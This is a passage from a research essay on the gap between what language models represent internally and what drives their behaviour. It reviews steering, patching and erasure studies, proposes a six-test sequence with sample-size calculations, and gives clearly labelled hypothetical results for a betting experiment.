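These findings favour the concept version of the thesis, but that version should add that whether a representation controls behaviour depends on the task as well as the concept. The same language representation was used in one task but not in another, so calling a concept "unused" without naming a task can mislead.

The study's lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its language and line-length tests used only 8 and 11 passages respectively. Swapping countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question changed the answer as intended in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for concepts that were already strongly present in the workspace. They worked poorly for numbers, either because the model handles numbers elsewhere or because the lens represents them poorly.

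### Whether training can close the gap

The training version predicts that rewarding a model for acting on what it knows should narrow the gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this in a game with several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. To do well over 50 presses, a player must try enough buttons to find a good one. A standard method gives each button the value

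mean reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. The method then chooses the highest value. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite value, so the player tries every button at least once.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations ranked the right button first 87% of the time. The paper reports that after a correct calculation, the model took the best action in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it chose the highest-valued button among those it had already tried, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%. The researchers call the failure to act on correct calculations a knowing-doing gap.

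This differs from a representation-action gap because the paper measured knowledge from the model's written reasoning, not its activations. The error may also have been in the reasoning. In the paper's example, Gemma correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values, but then wrote that the green button, at about 1.47, had the highest value. It pressed green, so its action matched its stated conclusion. The scoring counted the calculation as correct and the action as wrong, although the mistake came between them, when Gemma compared the values.

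Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that earned more reward. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried fell at first but had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000 training updates. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%.

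The paper says that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence for this is indirect. The researchers report measuring the gap only in the 27B model, before any such training. The trained models could play better because they use more of what they already knew, or because they learned to try more buttons. The 2B model, when trained to imitate the standard method, played about as well as the method itself, even when the training examples contained only actions. This shows that a small model can learn the right behaviour, but not that the behaviour draws on what the model knew before.

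The 2B model did much better when it could write out its reasoning before acting. When it had to press a button without writing anything first, reinforcement learning barely brought it to the level of the untrained model with written reasoning. Part of the benefit of training may therefore have come from improving the text the model wrote before acting, rather than from connecting its existing activations to the choice.

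Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can change which representations influence behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour. After training, representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the workspace during these uninterrupted situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

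The removal test matters because it links the better behaviour to particular representations, which the button experiments did not do. But it does not show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on a concept the model already represented but did not use. The training may instead have caused the model to represent the ethical concepts in situations where it previously had not.

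## Experiments that could tell the three explanations apart

A single steering experiment rarely distinguishes the three explanations, because any of them can account for one failure. Researchers can distinguish them better by running a sequence of six tests on the same concept and prompts.

Before starting, they should check that the behaviour responds to the concept in text. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take pairs of prompts that call for different answers and define the total effect of switching from the base prompt to the source prompt as

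T = z(source) − z(base)

where z is the log odds of the source prompt's answer over the base prompt's answer. If the two prompts differ only in the concept, T is what steering would achieve if it imitated the change perfectly. A failure to steer means little when T is near zero, so researchers should report steering effects as a share of T.

The prompts have to be matched because other differences between them can look like an effect of the concept. Across all of Walsh and Barkett's prompts, Gemma's bets were 84 francs higher for each additional standard deviation of projection onto the realisation direction. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject, the amount and other features of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

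### Test 1: a positive control in the same setting

The first test is to steer the same model at the same layer and tokens, with the same output format, along a direction that should work. For the bets, this could be the mean difference in activations between prompts that tell Gemma to bet boldly and prompts that tell it to bet cautiously. If that vector doesn't change the bets either, the failure of the realisation direction is almost no evidence about realisation. If it does, broken code and insensitive scoring become unlikely explanations.

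The output format matters because directions for one concept can differ between formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same task and found them nearly perpendicular. Walsh and Barkett's control asked for a label, while their experiment asked for two numbers, so even a strong result on the labels would have given limited reassurance about the experiment.

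Settings that work for the control also may not suit the concept. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers made small changes to the tokens and layers from which they extracted the vectors. An experiment should therefore allow as many tuning attempts for the concept as for the control, using prompts kept out of the final test.

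### Test 2: copying the full state

The second test replaces the whole activation at a site with the one from the matched prompt. If this changes the behaviour as expected but steering along the direction does not, the problem is probably the direction. If replacing the whole activation doesn't change the behaviour, the site may not influence the action, and a better vector there is unlikely to help.

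How much this test can show depends on where the vectors are copied. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every token's vector at one layer has an effect of exactly T, provided the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up, because everything the later layers receive then comes from the source prompt. This is a useful check on the code, but only copying fewer vectors, such as a single token's, can show where in the text the model holds the concept. In a film review given to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, two words carried the sentiment, and copying the vector of one of them at layer 10 moved the answer by only 0.09 T.

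A small effect could also mean that another token holds a second copy of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this by copying each part of the sentence together with one other part and measuring what the first added. Where the second part made a difference, it raised the effect by a median of only 0.002 T. Hidden copies of this kind therefore seem rare in their tasks, which were mostly about grammar, names and simple facts.

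### Test 3: training an intervention on the behaviour

A researcher can also train a vector to produce the behaviour, rather than deriving one from a probe or a mean difference. This can require little data. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites work in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors for safety-relevant behaviours from a single example.

The second half of the test checks whether the trained vector also changes how the model reads the concept. If a vector lowers Gemma's bets, the researcher can leave it in place, ask Gemma whether the loss in the prompt is realised, and run a probe. The probe has to be at a later layer than the steered one, because adding the vector can itself change the score of a probe at the steered layer.

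If the bets change but the reading does not, training has produced a vector that changes the bets without acting through the concept. If both change, the vector may still consist of two unrelated parts, one that changes the bets and one that changes the reading. Removing the part that lies along the concept direction and steering again would show whether the change in the bets depends on that part.

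### Test 4: erasing the concept

Erasure tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on the concept. The test should measure the fall in T, since a drop in accuracy may only reflect damage to something else. If realisation status affects the bets, erasing it should make Gemma bet similarly on the paper and realised versions of a prompt. Erasing the same number of random directions shows how much of the fall in T comes from damage alone. If T is near zero before erasure, the test is uninformative.

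Later layers can rebuild a concept from tokens that still carry it, so the erasure should cover every token and continue through the later layers. Even then, an unchanged T does not prove that the model never used the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive backup components can take over when researchers remove another component.

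### Test 5: the same tests at several sizes

The fifth test repeats the first four on models of different sizes from one family, retuning the layer and strength at each size and holding side effects equal. The scale explanation predicts that the effect of copying the full state, the effect of erasure, and T all grow with model size, while the positive control works at every size.

Trained vectors are a poor basis for this comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the largest effect that any single direction could have at the last layer. This effect, as a multiple of T, grew by a median of 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three models in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Llama families. A trained vector could therefore seem to control a larger model better even if that model's ordinary behaviour depended on the concept no more than a smaller model's did.

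### Test 6: changing the training

The last test compares models that differ in training or architecture. If post-training connects a concept to behaviour, T should be higher in the post-trained version of a model than in the base version, even if probe accuracy hardly changes. Running the sequence on a non-transformer such as Mamba would show whether the gap depends on the architecture.

Brief training would be a more direct test. Researchers could freeze Gemma's layers up to the one where the probe reads realisation status, then train the later layers on examples in which the right bet depends on that status. The frozen layers would represent the concept exactly as before, so if steering along the old direction now changes the bets, the later layers must have learned to use it. The earlier steering would then have failed because the later layers didn't use the direction, rather than because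 the direction was faulty. To check whether training had simply made the bets easier to change, researchers could train a second copy of the model on bets that depend on some other feature of the prompt, then steer it along the same direction.

The table collects the predictions. It assumes that the concept is readable and that the first attempt to steer failed.

| Test | Bad steering | Model too small | General separation |
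|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | Behaviour changes | Changes only in larger models | Little change at any size |
| 1. Positive control | May fail until retuned | Works | Works |
| 2. Copying the full state | Behaviour follows at the right site | Follows only in larger models | Does not follow at any size |
| 3. Trained intervention | Changes behaviour and reading together | Does so only in larger models | Changes behaviour without the reading, or fails |
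| 4. Erasure | T falls | T falls only in larger models | T hardly changes |
| 5. Several sizes | Retuning closes the gap at every size | Gap narrows with size | Gap persists |
| 6. Training to use the concept | Unnecessary | May work even in a small model | Closes the gap if training caused it, but not if the architecture did |

Rewriting the prompt and erasing the concept don't depend on finding a good steering vector, so they are the best ways to distinguish a poor steering method from the other two explanations. Only comparing models of different sizes can distinguish an effect of scale from a general separation of representation from action.

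### How a success can mislead

A strong enough push can produce the answer directly, so a successful intervention does not prove that the model uses the concept, though researchers often treat it as proof. For example, a vector added near the last layer may raise the probability of large numbers whatever the prompt is about. One check is to add the same vector on prompts where the concept is irrelevant. If it raises bets just as much when nobody has won or lost anything, it is promoting large bets directly rather than acting through the concept.

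Measuring several concepts at once also helps. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that each feature typically responded to only one concept, but steering a feature often affected many, even in idealised settings.

#### Activating a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, which arises when researchers patch only part of an activation. Let d be a direction that differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. Let m be a perpendicular direction that could change the output but has the same value in both prompts, so it is normally dormant. Both have length 1. A search for a direction that changes the output may find their combination,

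v = (d + m) / √2

If the two activations differ by δ along d, their projections onto v differ by δ/√2. Patching along v therefore adds

(δ/√2)v = (δ/2)d + (δ/2)m

The first term has no effect. The second changes the answer by moving the activation along m, although neither prompt moved it in that direction. The patch has created an effect that the model does not normally produce, even though it seems to have found where the model stores the concept. Copying the full activation adds only δd and leaves the answer unchanged, so the second test is a good check on the third.

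Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. They trained a direction in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the original name by 46.7%, whereas patching the block's whole activation increased it by 8%.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same mathematics fits a component with two active parts whose effects normally cancel, though they think it unlikely that so many components contain such pairs. The disagreement matters less for the question here, because on either reading patching along v can change the model's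 output, and the block as a whole still contributes little to its ordinary answer.

#### How common inflated effects are

Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest that trained interventions often exaggerate a site's effect on the model's answer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the other prompt's answer. In six small models, patching along the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the full state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For the word in the film review, the effect was 0.86 T with the trained direction and 0.09 T with the full state.

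For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the full state, so one part can move the answer by more than the full state does if the rest moves it back. Training that rewards ever larger effects selects such a part. At the last layer, the usual training objective gave median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to reach exactly T, its effect was a median of 3% away from T. Researchers running the third test should therefore aim for T rather than the largest possible effect.

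Makelov and colleagues consider patching in the residual stream less prone to illusions, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies on this advice to defend its own experiments. Patching there is not enough to prevent inflated effects, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found even though all their sites were in the residual stream. However, many of these effects were small, and an inflated effect does not prove that a dormant path was involved.

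When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept every later attention pattern as it was in the unpatched run, the trained direction at the word in the film review lost 89% of its effect, so most of that effect came from changing how later tokens attended. Under the same restriction, copying the full state kept 90% of its effect summed across all sites. Ordinary steering vectors may behave more like the full state. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that freezing attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. It also found that different steering methods at the same layer worked through interchangeable circuits, so agreement between methods at one layer is not independent confirmation.

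#### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions are misleading. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. None of their test prompts activated the pathways, so ordinary answers stayed the same. After an intervention, they switched the pathways off to see whether its success had depended on them.

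They trained interventions to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successes. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal was strong, that share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Distance from ordinary activations did not help identify the misleading successes. For the pronouns, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones.

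Misleading successes looked much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions, including mean differences, relied on abnormal activity. The main exception was a trained intervention in Qwen 2.5 7B that they had barred from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to rely on abnormal activity.

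Liu and Chen's low rates are good evidence that misleading successes in which single neurons leave their normal range are rare on these tasks. They are almost no evidence about misleading successes in which only the combination of neurons is unusual. In models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of the first kind but at most 2.6% of the second.

#### Steering vectors that match no concept feature

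If a steering vector works by activating a concept, it should resemble other descriptions of that concept inside the model. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of learned features. Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the 20 strongest.

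It was there at most 0.4% of the time for any of four steering methods at five layers, not significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated by formula, without training, mostly matched features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained on behaviour had the largest effects but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

This fits the worry that trained vectors bypass the concept, but it may partly reflect the autoencoder's limits. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that steering vectors differ from the activations autoencoders are trained on. Steering vectors can also point away from a feature, while an autoencoder can only add features. A fairer test would run the autoencoder on ordinary activations before and after steering and check whether the concept's feature becomes more active.

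Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Adding perpendicular components to their vectors left the steering nearly as effective. A successful steering vector therefore doesn't identify the direction the model itself uses, and it need not match the readable direction.

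### Redesigning the study of bets

Walsh and Barkett's experiment would suit this sequence well because its prompts already come in matched pairs. Researchers could use the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. At each size, they would first confirm that a probe can read realisation status, then run the same interventions: rewriting the prompt, copying the full state, steering along the mean difference at the original kind of site, steering with retuned settings, erasure, random directions and the bold-or-cautious control.

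They should copy the state at the words that describe the outcome as well as at the last token, because Gemma may retrieve the concept from those words when it writes the bet.

The scoring also needs to change. Of the 648 prompts, only 473 to 483 gave a valid bet both with and without steering, depending on the strength. At a push of −50, Gemma failed to return exactly two numbers on 106 of the 216 prompts written by a Sonnet model, but on only 46 of the 216 written by GPT-5.4. Averaging all valid bets, weighted by their probabilities, would keep every prompt and detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer.

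#### Three possible results

The table gives invented results for two of the model sizes. Each entry is the mean change in the bet, in francs, when a paper loss becomes a realised one or when an intervention imitates that change. The control steers the model towards caution.

| Intervention | A: 4B | A: 27B | B: 4B | B: 27B | C: 4B | C: 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | −40 | −42 | −1 | −38 | −1 | +1 |
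| Full state at the outcome words | −31 | −33 | 0 | −29 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference, one layer, last token | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference, retuned | −24 | −25 | −1 | −22 | 0 | −1 |
| Positive control | −60 | −58 | −55 | −60 | −57 | −61 |

Result A would support the method explanation, because it would mean the original failure came from the steering site. In this result, both models bet less after a realised loss, and steering with better settings reproduces more than half of that change.

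In result B, both models represent the difference, but only the large model's bets depend on it. The control works equally well in both, so the small model is not simply hard to steer. This would support the connection claim, that larger models' answers depend more on the concepts they represent. The single-layer push fails in both models, so repeating only the original experiment at 27 billion parameters would wrongly suggest that size makes no difference.

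Result C would show that neither model uses realisation status when it bets. This would be a separation of representation from action for one concept in one task. It need not be a fault, because a model has no obvious reason to copy a human bias. Erasing the concept should leave the bets unchanged. Brief training would then show whether the later layers can learn to use it.

### How many cases the tests need

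Small samples can't separate a weak effect from chance. In the grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues, a random direction produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases. Suppose a better direction would produce it in 10%. To detect that difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.036, this is 7.85 × 0.1247 / 0.0041, or about 240 cases with the concept direction and 240 with the random one.

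This sample size is a minimum for a single comparison of independent cases. A grid of four sizes and five interventions makes 20 comparisons, and a simple correction lowers the significance threshold for each to 0.25%, which raises the requirement to about 455 per group. Prompts written from the same template are not independent. If they come in groups of six with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.

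#### Why a null result needs a bound

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Suppose the concept direction and the random control are each tested on 240 cases, and the intended move occurs nine times in each group. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.4 to +3.4 percentage points, so the concept direction could still produce the move at nearly twice the control rate.

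To claim that a direction has no useful effect, researchers have to state beforehand how large an effect would matter, then show that the confidence interval for the effect lies within that bound. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the true rate is 3.6% in both groups, a study needs about 240 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is under 5 percentage points. With a bound of 2 points, it needs about 1,500 per group.

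For the bets, the bound should be a fraction of the effect of rewriting the prompt. If rewriting lowers the bet by 40 francs, a steering effect that is certainly below 10 francs would count as a failure. If rewriting changes nothing, the bound can't be set this way and has to be the smallest change in a bet that anyone would care about.

Bounds matter most for the general separation explanation, because most of its predictions in the table are of no effect. Without bounds, an imprecise experiment would always seem to support it.

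### What the tests cannot prove

No finite set of tests can prove that a concept never affects behaviour, because researchers can try only some prompts, sites and interventions. For example, a model that ignores realisation status in a bet might use it in financial advice. Researchers also can't prove that no direction would control the behaviour. Copying the full state helps rule out such a direction at the sites they tested, but not across combinations of sites.

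Claims about models in general also need a sample of concepts. If researchers tested 20 randomly chosen concepts and none controlled behaviour, up to 14% of all such concepts could still control it, at the 95% confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In practice, researchers pick concepts that are easy to define or seem important, so even this bound wouldn't strictly apply.

Mixed results are more likely than results that support only one of the three explanations. Retuning may recover half of T at every size, while the rest shrinks as models grow. Bad steering and small size would then both have contributed. Erasure may remove the effect in prompts about casinos but not in prompts about shares. A trained vector may lower the bets without changing the reading, even though copying the full state shows that the reading normally has a small influence.

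The two tests can also give conflicting results. If copying the full state changes the bets but erasure does not, the model may encode the concept in a second form that erasure did not remove. If erasure changes the bets but copying does not, erasure has probably removed something else as well, and the random-direction control was too weak to reveal it. Either conflict would be a reason to fix the weaker test before choosing an explanation.
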